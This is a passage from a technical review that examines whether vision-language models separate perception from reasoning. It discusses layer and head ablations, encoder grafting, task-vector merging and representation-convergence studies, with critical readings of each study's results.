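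The early feed-forward steps therefore seem to supply something the LLaVA models lack, but the experiment doesn't establish that late recognition is the cause. The researchers chose the position that should push the VLM most strongly toward the backbone's answer. The outputs they copied may also have contained the fact being asked for, since the text model retrieves facts in its early feed-forward steps. If the outputs already contained "Argentina", for example, copying them completed the second hop, recalling the fact, as well as the first, recognizing the entity.

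The other repair was to prompt the VLM to describe the image and identify its subject before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). Once the model has written the subject's name, it can process it as text from the first layer onward. LLaVA-1.5-13B gained nine points, and Pixtral-12B overtook its backbone. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less orderly answers.

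Some of these gains must have another cause, though. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 15 points although it had started only two points behind its backbone, and Gemma 3 12B gained six although it had not started behind its own. Writing a description may help these models pick out relevant details or recall facts more carefully, even when they recognise the subject early.

### From individuals to kinds

Most of the examples in this benchmark are individuals, such as a particular glacier, tower or ship. The probes used 50 kinds from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so information about kinds also arrives late in the LLaVA models. It is unknown whether this causes the same loss of recall for kinds, because Venhoff and colleagues did not score recall for them separately.

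The loss could well be smaller. A photograph of a heron may show a long bill and shallow water, whereas a photograph of the Eiffel Tower doesn't show who designed it. A VLM could infer from the bill and the water that the bird eats fish, without first identifying it as a heron. Training captions may also link the look of herons directly with fishing, so that the model needs no second hop.

A fairer test would ask for facts that the picture doesn't suggest, such as how many eggs the bird usually lays. Researchers could keep only the photographs in which LLaVA-1.5 correctly names the bird, then ask it the question twice, once with the picture and once with the word "heron" instead. If LLaVA-1.5 did worse with the picture, the two-hop problem would apply to kinds as well.

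### A common space in the middle layers

The two-hop account assumes that pictures eventually reach a form that the backbone can use like text. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model represents inputs with the same meaning in similar ways in its middle layers, whether they are English, Chinese, computer code, sound or images. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that one region of the brain integrates information from the separate senses.

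For images, they tested whether a picture's vector was more similar to that of its own caption than to those of other captions:

sim(image, own caption) > sim(image, other caption)

In LLaVA-7B and Chameleon-7B, the representations of 1,000 photographs were on average more similar to those of their own captions than to those of wrong captions, although neither model's training objective directly rewards this similarity. But this could be true even if images and text occupied largely separate regions of the space, for example with similarities of 0.12 for the right caption and 0.10 for a wrong one. In LLaVA models, Venhoff and colleagues found average similarities of only 0.06 to 0.08 between the projector's output and the backbone's word vectors.

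Wu and colleagues also applied the logit lens to plain red, green, blue and black images. In the best layers of LLaVA, the closest word named the right colour at just over 20 per cent of the positions. The vectors at the other positions either lack this information or hold it in a form the logit lens does not pick up.

Wu and colleagues' intervention in Chameleon is stronger evidence. They showed the model an image with two colours, replaced the vectors for one of them with a vector derived from the word for a third colour, and asked about the colours. Using two colours let them check that the model wasn't just repeating the inserted word regardless of the question. They report that the change reliably led the model to give the new colour for the altered part. Later components must therefore have been able to use a word's vector in place of an image's. The test covered only 48 such combinations,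 all with plain colours. The kind of bird in a picture, such as a heron, is harder to isolate than a colour.

### Convergence between separate models

Huh and colleagues proposed the broader Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024. It holds that as neural networks improve, they converge toward a common representation of the world, even if some learn only from images and others only from text. The evidence comes from separately trained networks, so it bears on VLMs indirectly. If an image encoder and a language model already arranged kinds of object in the same pattern, a small projector might be enough to connect them.

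Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image and its caption, they found the ten nearest images according to a vision model and the ten nearest captions according to a language model, then counted the matches. Two matches out of ten give a score of 0.2, and chance gives about 0.01. Better language models tended to score higher. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports that the images people prefer for a caption align more closely with a language model's vectors for that caption.

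Model size alone can produce part of this trend. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, point out that some similarity measures rise with the number of dimensions, even for unrelated data. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by comparing the scores with those obtained after shuffling the captions among the images. The correlation with the language model's ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for the overlap of nearest neighbours. They conclude that networks' representations converge on which items are close together but not on the distances between them.

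Vision and language models may represent the same items less similarly than tests on small collections suggest. In a collection of 1,024 images, even nearest neighbours can be quite different from each other because nothing closer is available. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score for how well one vision model and one language model agreed on nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in large collections. Agreement stayed stable when the researchers increased the number of neighbours they compared in proportion to the size of the collection. In their view, vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently. For a photograph of a car, for example, a vision model may find a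 car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

If they are right, the networks agree on what is needed to answer the heron question, and it doesn't matter much whether they also agree about which two herons are most alike. However, Koepke and colleagues' own results leave some doubt about where the disagreement lies. They compared how vision and language models ordered images by similarity, and took the agreement between two vision models as the highest level to expect. Agreement between vision and language models reached 77 to 85 per cent of that level within single ImageNet classes, and about 84 per cent between classes (0.79 against 0.94). By this measure, the models disagree about as much between classes as within them.

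Studies also disagree about whether newer language models continue the trend. Koepke and colleagues found that alignment levelled off for recent models on the Wikipedia data. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that better models did align more closely when the captions were accurate and informative, even after those captions were shortened to a tenth of their length. Alignment correlated clearly with scores on tests of general knowledge and science, but not on a test of arithmetic.

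Herbst and colleagues also compared these models with CLIP and SigLIP 2. On detailed captions, both had less neighbour overlap than some pairs of vision and language models that were trained separately. Yet CLIP can match a photograph to a name, which a pair of unconnected models can't do. Neighbour overlap is therefore a poor guide to whether one network can use another's vectors.

Other critics object to inferring a shared representation from similarity scores. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) ranks the criteria for alignment by strength, and places the hypothesis near the top and its evidence from neighbour overlap near the bottom. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that some of the measured alignment may be spurious correlation, and that a stronger version of the hypothesis would have to take into account how networks use their representations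 in tasks. *The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts the convergence but argues that it is toward language in particular. Convergence toward language might help a language backbone use an encoder's output, though the paper describes its explanation as an interpretation, not a proof.

### One reasoner or two

Within a single VLM, the exchange test is better evidence than any of these similarity scores because it checks whether components can use the other kind of input. It does not show whether the model has one reasoner or two.

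The case for one reasoner is that, at the query and answer positions, the components used for text and those used for pictures can replace each other. Both may belong to a single pool with more capacity than any one question needs. Nikankin and colleagues' search could make such a pool look like two separate circuits, because if two groups of heads do the same work, a slight difference in activity could put one group above the cut-off for text and the other above the cut-off for pictures. A function also needn't have its own set of neurons, as the tanh network showed.

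The model may contain two overlapping systems, since it normally relies on different components for images and text even when the question is the same. Visual training may have built a new route beside the one the backbone learned from text, and both routes could do the same job because training rewarded the same answers. Koepke and colleagues cite research in which networks agreed in function although their internal representations did not match. But two systems that represented information in entirely different forms should have failed the exchange test, so if there are two, their representations must share some common form by the time the model processes the question.

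The evidence from factual recall differs between models. The LLaVA models seem unable to use the backbone's early recall steps with pictures, so it is hard to argue that they use a single recall mechanism for pictures and text. Venhoff and colleagues report that Gemma 3 12B uses the same sites for pictures and names, but Nikankin and colleagues found almost no shared components at its data positions. Both can be right, because the first study scored whole attention and feed-forward steps, while the second scored single heads and neurons. Gemma 3 may retrieve facts in the same layers but with different neurons for pictures and names.

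Ablation could help decide between the two readings. Nikankin and colleagues kept a circuit and disrupted everything else. A researcher could instead remove only the text circuit's query components from the full model, test it on both text and pictures, and then do the same with the visual circuit's query components. If each removal impaired performance only on its own kind of input, the model would have two routes that can fail separately, even though each can perform the other's function. If both removals impaired performance on both kinds of input, the result would favour a single reasoner. If neither had much effect, other components could be compensating, and the researcher would have to remove both sets at once.

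## Whether one part can be exchanged while the other stays fixed

Nikankin and colleagues exchanged small groups of components inside one model. Engineers also exchange whole networks, connecting a new encoder to an existing language model or a new language model to an existing encoder. A supporter of the two-part view could argue from this practice as follows:

1. Engineers can replace the encoder or the backbone, keep the other fixed and still have a working VLM.
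2. The fixed network depends on the new one only through the vectors that pass between them.
3. Those vectors are a narrow interface, which carries the results of perception and little else.
4. The encoder and the backbone are therefore separate parts, one that perceives and one that reasons.

The second premise is true of any adapter model, because the adapter is the only connection between its encoder and backbone. The first is less certain, because engineers usually have to do some training to make the new pair work, and this may fit one network to the other. The third depends on the model, because the backbone may still have to finish the recognition.

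### Joining networks that trained separately

In an early test at DeepMind, *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021) kept a seven-billion-weight language model fixed and trained an image encoder from scratch so that the language model would write captions. The error passed back through the language model but adjusted only the encoder, which turned each picture into two vectors.

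The finished system, called Frozen, scored 29.5 per cent on VQAv2's questions about photographs, although it had trained only on captions. A version whose language model was also fine-tuned scored 24.0. However, a control version trained with blacked-out images scored 26.2, so the images added only about three points.

Frozen could also combine a picture with facts from text. In one hand-picked example, given a photograph of an aeroplane and asked who invented it, it answered the Wright brothers. Its training captions used general words such as "person" in place of names, so it must have learned this fact from text. On questions that need outside knowledge, with four solved examples in the prompt, it scored 12.6 per cent, against 6.6 for a version with a language model of 400 million weights. These results fit the two-part view but only weakly support the first premise. The encoder had been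 trained to make this particular language model produce the right words, so the two networks were not independent.

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) connected three pretrained image encoders, one at a time, to GPT-J, a text-only model with six billion weights. They kept the encoders and GPT-J fixed and trained only a matrix P that turns each encoder vector v into Pv. A linear map can't do much recognition on its own. They then had GPT-J caption photographs of 50 kinds of animal and counted how many captions named the right animal.

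| Encoder | What it trained on | Vectors per image | Right animal named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Images with captions | 144 | 59% |
| NF-ResNet-50 | Images with category labels | 2 | 43% |
| BEiT | Images alone | 196 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet-50, untrained | Nothing | 2 | 0.4% |

With BEiT, the language model often named a similar animal instead of the right one. The wrong animal shared about 62 per cent of the listed properties, such as claws or a jungle habitat, with the real one, and the overlap was similar for mistakes made with the other trained encoders. BEiT therefore conveyed what an animal was like but not its kind. Probes confirmed that its vectors typically held less fine-grained information about kinds, so the linear map was not the only obstacle. When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEiT fine-tuned to classify images, its caption score on one benchmark rose from 18.9 to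 45.3, slightly above CLIP's 43.9.

In these experiments, the language model stayed the same, and the ability to name kinds depended on which encoder was used. GPT-J could not compensate for what BEiT lacked, but the backbone of LLaVA-1.5-13B could compensate for blocked encoder layers, perhaps because it had been trained on images and GPT-J had not.

The NF-ResNet-50 result also supports the third premise, at least for photographs of one animal. Two vectors of 4,096 numbers each make 8,192 numbers, about one per cent of what Qwen3.5-9B's projector passes on for the heron. Even with this narrow interface, the model named 43 per cent of the animals. But Merullo and colleagues did not control for the number of vectors, and their result doesn't show that a model whose connection has a hundred times the capacity uses it in the same way.

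### Moving an encoder to another backbone

A stricter test of the first premise allows no training after the exchange. In *Zero-Shot Vision Encoder Grafting via LLM Surrogates*, Yue, Singla and colleagues (2025) built small stand-ins for Llama 3.2 3B, a text-only model with 28 layers, by replacing eleven consecutive layers with one. They trained an encoder and projector to work with each stand-in, then connected the encoder and projector to the full Llama.

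The scores below are for POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a named object is in the picture. The layers are numbered from 0.

| Stand-in used for training | Score with the stand-in | Score with the full Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 16 to 26 replaced | 70.4 | 80.1 |
| Layers 1 to 11 replaced | 63.2 | 2.7 |
| Layers 16 to 26 replaced, earlier layers retrained | 84.4 | 22.3 |

An encoder trained with the full Llama from the start scored 81.7, so the first exchange barely lowered the score. In the third row, retraining the stand-in's early layers gave the best results before the encoder was moved to the full Llama, so the encoder and stand-in could recognise objects well together. But the full Llama, whose early layers had not changed in the same way, could not use the encoder's vectors.

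The two low scores are far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, which suggests that many answers were not a usable yes or no. In one failed exchange, Llama's answer was that there was no image. The encoder probably still encoded the differences between the objects, but in a form that only its own stand-in could use.

Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, where the moved encoder worked better when the stand-in had kept more of the early layers. The first premise therefore holds here only if the old and new backbones share their early layers. The experiment doesn't show whether those layers continue the visual processing or simply read the encoder's format.

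Engineers can also agree on a format in advance. *Decoupling Vision and Language* (2026) anchors an encoder's output to a codebook, a list of vectors that serves as a common vocabulary. An encoder adapted to new subject areas with a 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2 model raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B from 46.74 to 59.98 per cent and also improved results with other backbones. Similarity between backbones still mattered. For the smallest Qwen2.5 model, an encoder adapted with the small Qwen2 worked better than one adapted with the much larger VILA-U-7B, possibly because the two Qwen models process visual tokens in more similar ways.

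If two parts contribute independently, the effect of changing one should not depend on which version of the other is used. *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests this in a CLIP-style model fine-tuned on bird species. With the image and text encoders both from epoch 20, the model scored 17.63 per cent on birds held out from training. Using the image encoder from epoch 60 lowered the score by 2.48 points, and using the later text encoder lowered it by 0.54. Using both later encoders lowered it by 3.13 points, close to the 3.02 obtained by adding the two separate drops.

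Independent parts should behave that way, but the two encoders in such a model interact only when the model compares their final vectors, and both came from one training run. In a VLM, the backbone processes the encoder's vectors through many layers. *Encoder Winners Do Not Reliably Transfer Across VLA Backbone Scale* (2026) put different encoders into two frozen models that control robots, training only a small connecting module. It found that the best encoder for one backbone was not reliably the best for a backbone of another size. How well an encoder works therefore depends partly on how the backbone processes its output.

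### Adding a maths model to the backbone

Model merging exchanges the changes that training made to a network's weights, without exchanging the network. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, used it to give VLMs better mathematical reasoning without further training. They took a VLM's backbone and a maths model that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same text-only model. If θ_base stands for the weights of that common ancestor, the two task vectors are

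τ_vlm = θ_vlm − θ_base

τ_reason = θ_reason − θ_base

and the merged backbone is

θ_merged = θ_base + λτ_vlm + (1 − λ)τ_reason.

Chen and colleagues set λ to 0.9. If a weight is 1.0 in the ancestor, 1.2 in the VLM and 0.7 in the maths model, the merged weight is 1.0 + 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × (−0.3) = 1.15. They left the encoder and projector unchanged.

Their main VLM was the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-NeXT. The table shows its percentage accuracy before and after they added Dart-Prop, a task vector from a model fine-tuned on written maths problems. MathVerse varies how much of the information in each maths problem appears in the picture, and MathVista mixes maths problems with general questions about images.

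| Questions | LLaVA-NeXT | With Dart-Prop |
|---|---|---|
| MathVerse, overall | 20.1 | 23.7 |
| MathVerse, mostly in text | 25.9 | 30.7 |
| MathVerse, entirely in the picture | 16.0 | 17.4 |
| MathVista, maths | 25.4 | 28.9 |
| MathVista, general | 51.7 | 48.7 |

Performance improved most on problems posed mostly in text, and it fell on general questions. This is roughly what we would expect if Dart-Prop improved a reasoner but not perception. The maths model had learned from text alone, yet its changes also helped on problems with pictures, so the merged backbone must use at least some of the same weights for both text and pictures.

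The merged model may have improved mainly by writing longer answers, though. Its answers to geometry and algebra questions became more than 250 per cent longer, and accuracy rose almost in proportion to the increase in length. LLaVA-NeXT may already have been able to do some of this reasoning but tended to answer too briefly. The cause of the loss on general questions is also unclear, because setting λ to 0.9 shrinks the changes from visual training by a tenth. Testing a model with 0.9τ_vlm and no maths vector would measure how much of the loss comes from that reduction alone.

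The method was less successful in other VLMs. The 76-billion-parameter InternVL2 gained about one point on most benchmarks, and most of the reasoning vectors did not help Idefics2-8B. Chen and colleagues suggest that Idefics2 had already been trained on similar maths data.

### Putting the old layers back

Chen and colleagues then tried to locate perception and reasoning within LLaVA-NeXT. One layer at a time, they replaced the attention or feed-forward weights with those of the text-only model from which LLaVA-NeXT was trained. Accuracy on MathVista's general questions fell more when they did this in early layers than in late ones, while accuracy on the maths questions rose. They conclude that visual training improved perception mainly in the early layers and somewhat weakened reasoning.

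Chen and colleagues next replaced the merged model's layers with LLaVA-NeXT's, one at a time, to undo the effect of merging in each layer. Accuracy on maths questions fell most when they replaced middle and late layers, while accuracy on general questions changed little. They conclude that perception and step-by-step reasoning occupy distinct regions that can be "largely disentangled".

The perception and reasoning regions overlap more than that suggests. The researchers mark the drop in maths accuracy as starting at the fifth layer, which leaves most of the 32-layer backbone on the reasoning side. When they disabled layers by setting every weight in a module to the same small value, the early-to-middle layers of LLaVA-NeXT mattered most for both general and maths questions. Disabling those layers lowered accuracy by up to 25 points on general questions and 10 on maths. After merging, nearly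 every layer contributed to maths.

Disabling a layer this way is a crude test, because damage to an early layer also disrupts everything that depends on its output. Restoring old weights is less disruptive, but it measures where a particular round of training made a useful difference. If the ancestor's layer 20 was already good at reasoning and later training did not change it, restoring its old weights would have no effect.

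The general questions also measure perception poorly because, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, many of them require knowledge. Text-only models use their early layers to retrieve facts about named things, so restoring or disabling those layers might impair recall and leave recognition intact. A test with herons and buses would have to score naming the object separately from recalling facts about it.

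If the early layers of the language backbone do perceive, swapping encoders would replace only some of the components that do the perceiving.

### What merging requires

Merging works only between models with a common ancestor. A network's neurons have no fixed order, so two networks trained from different starting points could represent feathers with neuron 12 in one and neuron 700 in the other. Averaging their weights would then mix unrelated features. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to cause this problem. The reasoner that Chen and colleagues added was therefore a slightly altered copy of the backbone already there, so the merge's success is not evidence that a separately developed reasoner would fit. Merging also can't be used on a model that learned from images and text from the start and has no text-only ancestor.

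Even when two models were trained from the same base model, adding the weight changes from one to the other does not always work. Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Can MLLMs Absorb Math Reasoning Abilities from LLMs as Free Lunch?* that adding a maths vector (the weight changes from maths training) to all layers of a VLM lowered its MathVerse score from 11.3 to 9.8 per cent. Adding it only to selected layers raised the score to 13.4 per cent. Maths training had changed the weights more than visual training had, so simple addition could overwhelm the visual changes.

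They selected the layers where the strongest direction of change in the maths model was most similar to the strongest direction of change in the VLM. They interpret these as the layers that the VLM already uses for maths. The best places to add maths were therefore where the two kinds of training had changed the models most similarly. This should not have happened if visual training had mainly built a separate perceptual part, because the two kinds of training should then have had little in common.

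Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *FRISM*, argue that whole layers are too coarse a unit. They used singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength s. They add the changes from a reasoning model to each weight matrix of the VLM piece by piece:

W_merged = W_vlm + λ Σᵢ gᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each gate gᵢ lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only the gates. It rewards large additions but penalises any change in the model's answers about ordinary photographs. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B merged with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on six reasoning and three perception benchmarks.

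| Method | Reasoning | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| No merging | 47.4 | 82.9 |
| Plain addition, weight 0.10 | 46.4 | 82.4 |
| Plain addition, weight 0.15 | 26.9 | 69.0 |
| Plain addition, weight 0.20 | 23.8 | 67.5 |
| FRISM | 49.4 | 83.0 |

Huang and colleagues describe a trade-off between reasoning and vision, but plain addition made this model worse at both. At a weight of 0.15, adding a vector from a reasoning model lowered reasoning by 20 points and perception by 14, which looks more like general damage than a trade-off. The decline was much milder with a different reasoning model, OpenThinker3-7B, so adding reasoning to this VLM does not have to cause so large a decline.

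FRISM's own result is better evidence for separate directions within a layer. With one gate for a whole layer, the reasoning average was only 47.9. In a model with 3 billion weights, splitting the changes at random gave 41.3 per cent on MathVista, while FRISM's split by direction gave 45.0. The original model scored 40.5. Some of the changes that help reasoning can therefore be added with little effect on vision. Testing for a double dissociation would also require removing directions from the finished model.

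### Passing only words

A system can meet the third premise by design if its visual side sends the language model only text. The language model then needs no projector, and engineers can swap in another language model that has never been connected to a visual module.

*Analyzing the Roles of Language and Vision in Learning from Limited Data* (Chen, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) tests how well text can stand in for a picture in recognising 86 basic-level kinds, such as crabs and guinea pigs. GPT-4V, an early commercial VLM, classified 90.1 per cent of the photographs correctly. GPT-4 received only the tags that people had attached to the photographs online, with the name of the kind removed, and three solved examples per kind. It scored 69.8 per cent. Replacing the names of the kinds with invented words, so that GPT-4 could make less use of what it knew about them, lowered the score to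 37.0 per cent.

Tags such as "aquarium" and "saltwater" evidently let a language model infer many kinds without seeing them. But people chose the tags by looking at the photographs, so this experiment replaced machine vision with human vision.

*Free the Language Model From the Vision Encoder* (Xu and Sankar, September 2026) compares Qwen2.5, an unmodified text-only model given automatically generated descriptions of images, with Qwen2.5-VL, which was given the images themselves. The images came from a robot on a university campus. To produce the descriptions, object detectors found things such as benches, and a fixed program converted each object's kind, direction and distance into a short text. Both models answered the same 1,328 multiple-choice questions about the scenes, each with three options. The table shows their accuracy in per cent.

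| Input and training | 3 billion weights | 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Question only, no scene | 41.4 | 40.9 |
| Image | 69.1 | 74.6 |
| Text from the detectors | 76.7 | 78.9 |
| Text from human annotations | 92.5 | 97.0 |

The text system did better at both sizes, but Xu and Sankar had fine-tuned its detectors on similar scenes, and the detectors could use two cameras to judge distance. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-weight VLM and a text model of the same size on 16,000 examples each, the models scored 84.4 and 84.0 per cent, with no statistically clear difference.

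The original advantage might have come from the text model matching words, since the program described distances with the same phrases that appeared in the answers, such as "under 5 m". But rewording all the questions and answers did not remove the advantage, which was 4.1 points for the smaller model and 7.4 for the larger. Giving distances as numbers removed 71 per cent of the original advantage for the smaller model and 83 per cent for the larger, because the program had been doing part of the reasoning by sorting distances into the categories that the questions required.

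The division between perception and reasoning in this system is therefore only approximate. The program selects what to include according to the type of question expected, and the language model corrects some perceptual mistakes. The model answered 310 questions correctly where a fixed rule applied to the same detections gave the wrong answer.

The system lets researchers tell visual errors from reasoning errors. With perfect descriptions, the 7-billion-weight model answered almost every question correctly, so most of its errors with real detections began on the visual side. A model with 0.5 billion weights scored only 61.5 per cent even with perfect descriptions, so its limit was reasoning. This comparison is harder to make in an ordinary VLM, because no one can write out the correct visual tokens by hand. The equal performance after training also doesn't show that the VLM is organised in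 the same way.

A text description also omits whatever its author did not anticipate. Xu and Sankar wrote 3,974 further questions that required judgements outside the program's vocabulary, such as how many objects lay within a certain radius. On these, the text system led the VLM by 4.1 points at the larger size and had no clear lead at the smaller size. On the main test, the larger text model had already scored 6.2 points below the VLM on questions about which kind of object was nearest. If a detector misses an object, the language model cannot look for it again.

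For the heron, a detector trained on COCO's categories would report "bird", along with a position and a distance. A language model could infer from this that the animal probably has feathers, but not that it has a long bill or is standing in water. A longer description could include both, but its details would have to be chosen before the question is known. In a VLM, the 196 visual tokens are still available when the backbone processes the question, so the model can select details relevant to it.

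## Whether perception and reasoning use different layers, heads and neurons

Swapping encoders reveals little about which parts of the backbone do what. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which several of the experiments below use, has 28 layers, each with 28 attention heads and thousands of feed-forward neurons. Perception and reasoning could use different layers, or different heads or neurons within the same layers, so researchers have to test layers, heads and neurons separately.

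### Visual tasks at different depths

Shi, Yu and Yang (2025), in *Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs*, looked for the layers where a model uses the image for a given task. They made pairs of images that differ in one respect, such as the number of objects. While the model generated its answer about one image, they replaced the visual tokens at a single layer with those from the other image. If the answer changed, the model had been using the visual tokens at that layer.

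In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the swap had its largest effect on reading a printed word at layer 22, where it changed 92.8 per cent of the answers. The effect peaked at layer 18 for locating an object and at layer 12 for counting. Shi and colleagues conclude that each of these functions occupies only two or three layers. That is too narrow for counting, because they also place counting at layers 14 to 16 and list twelve layers where a swap had any effect on it.

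Object recognition did not fit the pattern, because its effect was strongest in layers 0 to 10 but continued through almost the whole network. The test was also cruder than the others. It paired a photograph of an object, such as a cat, with a blank canvas and asked whether there was a cat, so a model that could tell only that the picture contained something would have produced the same result. Pairing a photograph of a heron with one of a stork would have been a better test of whether the model recognises kinds of object.

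In a second experiment, they removed the visual tokens from the last layers altogether. The table gives Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores for identifying whether a named object is present (POPE), answering spatial questions, and reading text.

| Layers without visual tokens | Object present | Spatial questions | Reading text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.1 | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Last 4 | 86.3 | 81.0 | 76.3 |
| Last 8 | 86.2 | 80.6 | 5.5 |
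| Last 12 | 79.5 | 69.1 | 3.7 |

By layer 20, the positions that produce the answer already contain enough information to determine whether an object is present. The last eight layers could be doing something other than perception for that question, but reading text still requires the image in those layers. Perception therefore ends at different depths for different tasks, as in the LLaVA models.

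*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) found that bypassing the first six layers for visual tokens preserved or slightly improved general performance, so the early peak for recognition does not show that early layers do the recognising. Both results would make sense if the encoder had already identified the object. The tokens would then carry the object's kind from the start, so swapping them would matter at whichever layers the model uses them, even if the early layers added little.

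### Heads for eight functions

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*, looked for specialised attention heads with the CogVision dataset. They took 2,000 questions from existing tests of visual reasoning and had GPT-4.1 split them into sub-questions that each need one ability. After people checked the sub-questions and their labels, 1,409 questions and 5,744 sub-questions remained.

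In one example, the model has to decide whether a cell in a picture is eukaryotic. The sub-questions ask:

- what features are visible (low-level visual reception);
- what those features are, namely cell walls and nuclei (visual knowledge recall);
- how eukaryotic cells differ from prokaryotic ones (language knowledge recall);
- which type this cell is (decision-making).

The other four labels are understanding text, mathematics, inference and high-level visual reception, which includes recognising objects. Naming a heron would fall under high-level visual reception, and recalling what herons eat would fall under language knowledge recall.

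To find the heads for each function, Jiang and colleagues recorded every head's output while the model wrote the most informative words of its answer. They trained a probe for each head and function to distinguish correct answers to that kind of sub-question from correct answers to the other kinds. Guessing would be right half the time. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fewer than 7 per cent of the heads had probes that were more than 90 per cent accurate for any function. The figure was about 2 per cent for both high-level visual reception and mathematics.

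These probes may overstate how specialised the heads are. Each probe also received the average output of the whole layer, so its accuracy did not depend on the head alone. A probe could also succeed by detecting that the model was writing a number, as it often does in answers about mathematics. Jiang and colleagues checked that the eight groups had similar phrasing and length, but not that their answers used similar kinds of words.

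Removing heads is a better test. For each function, the researchers took the 10 per cent of heads with the most accurate probes and reduced their output to almost zero. The table shows the percentage of answers to high-level visual questions that were unaffected, according to a measure of text similarity.

| Model | Random heads removed | High-level visual heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 86.1 | 16.7 |
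| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.5 | 73.8 |
| InternVL3-2B | 88.8 | 76.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | 91.3 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 67.6 | 63.5 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 38.7 | 21.2 |

Removing the chosen heads lowered scores more than removing random ones in every model, but only Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which was fragile in general, depended on the chosen heads almost completely. It scored zero on mathematics without its mathematics heads, compared with 66 per cent when random heads were removed. Removing its inference heads reduced its inference score from 85 to 1 per cent. Some of these heads may be necessary for producing any sensible answer.

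Jiang and colleagues therefore also removed the heads for one function and tested another. They report that removing a function's own heads impaired it more than removing unrelated ones. For example, visual knowledge recall was impaired more by removing its own heads than by removing those for language knowledge recall. If this holds in both directions for a pair of functions, it is a double dissociation. However, they did not match the sub-questions for difficulty, and 18 per cent of the selected heads in Qwen2.5-VL-7B served more than one function.

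Removing visual heads also impaired reasoning. Without its high-level visual heads, Qwen2.5-VL-3B got only 34 per cent of the later mathematical steps and 54 per cent of the later inferences right, though it had originally answered all of them correctly. This is weak evidence that reasoning uses those heads, because the input to each later step included the model's own earlier answers. If it misnamed an object, it then had to reason from that mistake.

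The results were much less consistent on questions outside CogVision. OK-VQA asks questions about photographs that require outside knowledge, much like asking whether the bird in a picture eats fish. Removing the high-level visual heads lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score from 54 to 7 per cent, but the other five models' scores changed by three points or less. Jiang and colleagues describe a significant drop across all the models, which these numbers do not support. If the selected heads were the part that recognises objects, all six models should have done much worse.

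Strengthening the heads had small effects. Jiang and colleagues shifted each head's output from its average on wrong answers toward its average on right ones. In their main example, InternVL3-8B's score on visual knowledge recall rose from 88.5 to 91.7 per cent, or three more correct answers out of 96. On high-level visual questions, no model gained more than 1.2 points, and one lost three points.

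### Counting as perception and as reasoning

CogVision classifies counting as mathematics, while Shi and colleagues treat it as a visual function. Both choices are reasonable, because a model that counts herons has to pick out each bird and then arrive at a total.

*Counting Circuits* (Che, Xue and colleagues, 2026) traced how Qwen2.5-VL-7B counts, using pairs of pictures that differed in their number of black dots, such as three and five, but otherwise had matching layouts. The study patched internal vectors from a run on one picture into a run on the other and checked whether the model then gave the first picture's number. Patching the visual tokens had a strong effect before layer 15. From layer 15 onward this effect fell sharply, while patching the last position in the prompt became more effective and peaked at layer 23. The number therefore moves from the image positions to the answer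 position in the middle of the network.

Patching single heads showed that 43 of the 784, or 5.5 per cent, had a substantial influence on the count. Che and colleagues used HeadLens, their variant of the logit lens, to translate a head's output into the words it most promotes. Some heads in layers 18 to 24 attend to the dots and promote number words, so they seem to turn visual information into a number. Other heads, in late layers, hardly attend to the image but promote the number that the model then gives, so they seem to collect the output of earlier heads. Another group, mostly in layer 1, detects colours and shapes.

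This sequence looks like perception in some heads followed by a step closer to reasoning in others. But the route that carries a number to the answer position might carry other visual information too, so Che and colleagues compared tasks. For each task, they replaced the output of one head at a time with its average and listed the 20 heads whose replacement hurt performance most. The heads for naming colours hardly overlapped with those for any other task. Counting shared more than 33 per cent of its important heads with tasks that need more reasoning, such as visual mathematics. If that figure is the number of shared heads divided by the total number of different heads on the two lists, at least 10 of the 20 heads were the same.

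Training had similar effects. Che and colleagues fine-tuned the model to count the objects in 8,000 simple pictures of dots and polygons. They also trained it to attend to the objects and sharpened the attention of important heads. Its average score on three general tests of visual understanding and reasoning rose by 1.5 points. The same method, applied to colours and shapes, brought no such gain.

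Naming colours may therefore be more separate from reasoning than counting is. Recognising a kind of object could resemble either. Che and colleagues did not include that task in their comparison of heads, and "heron" is linked to many more facts than "grey" is.

### How DISCO selects heads for one skill

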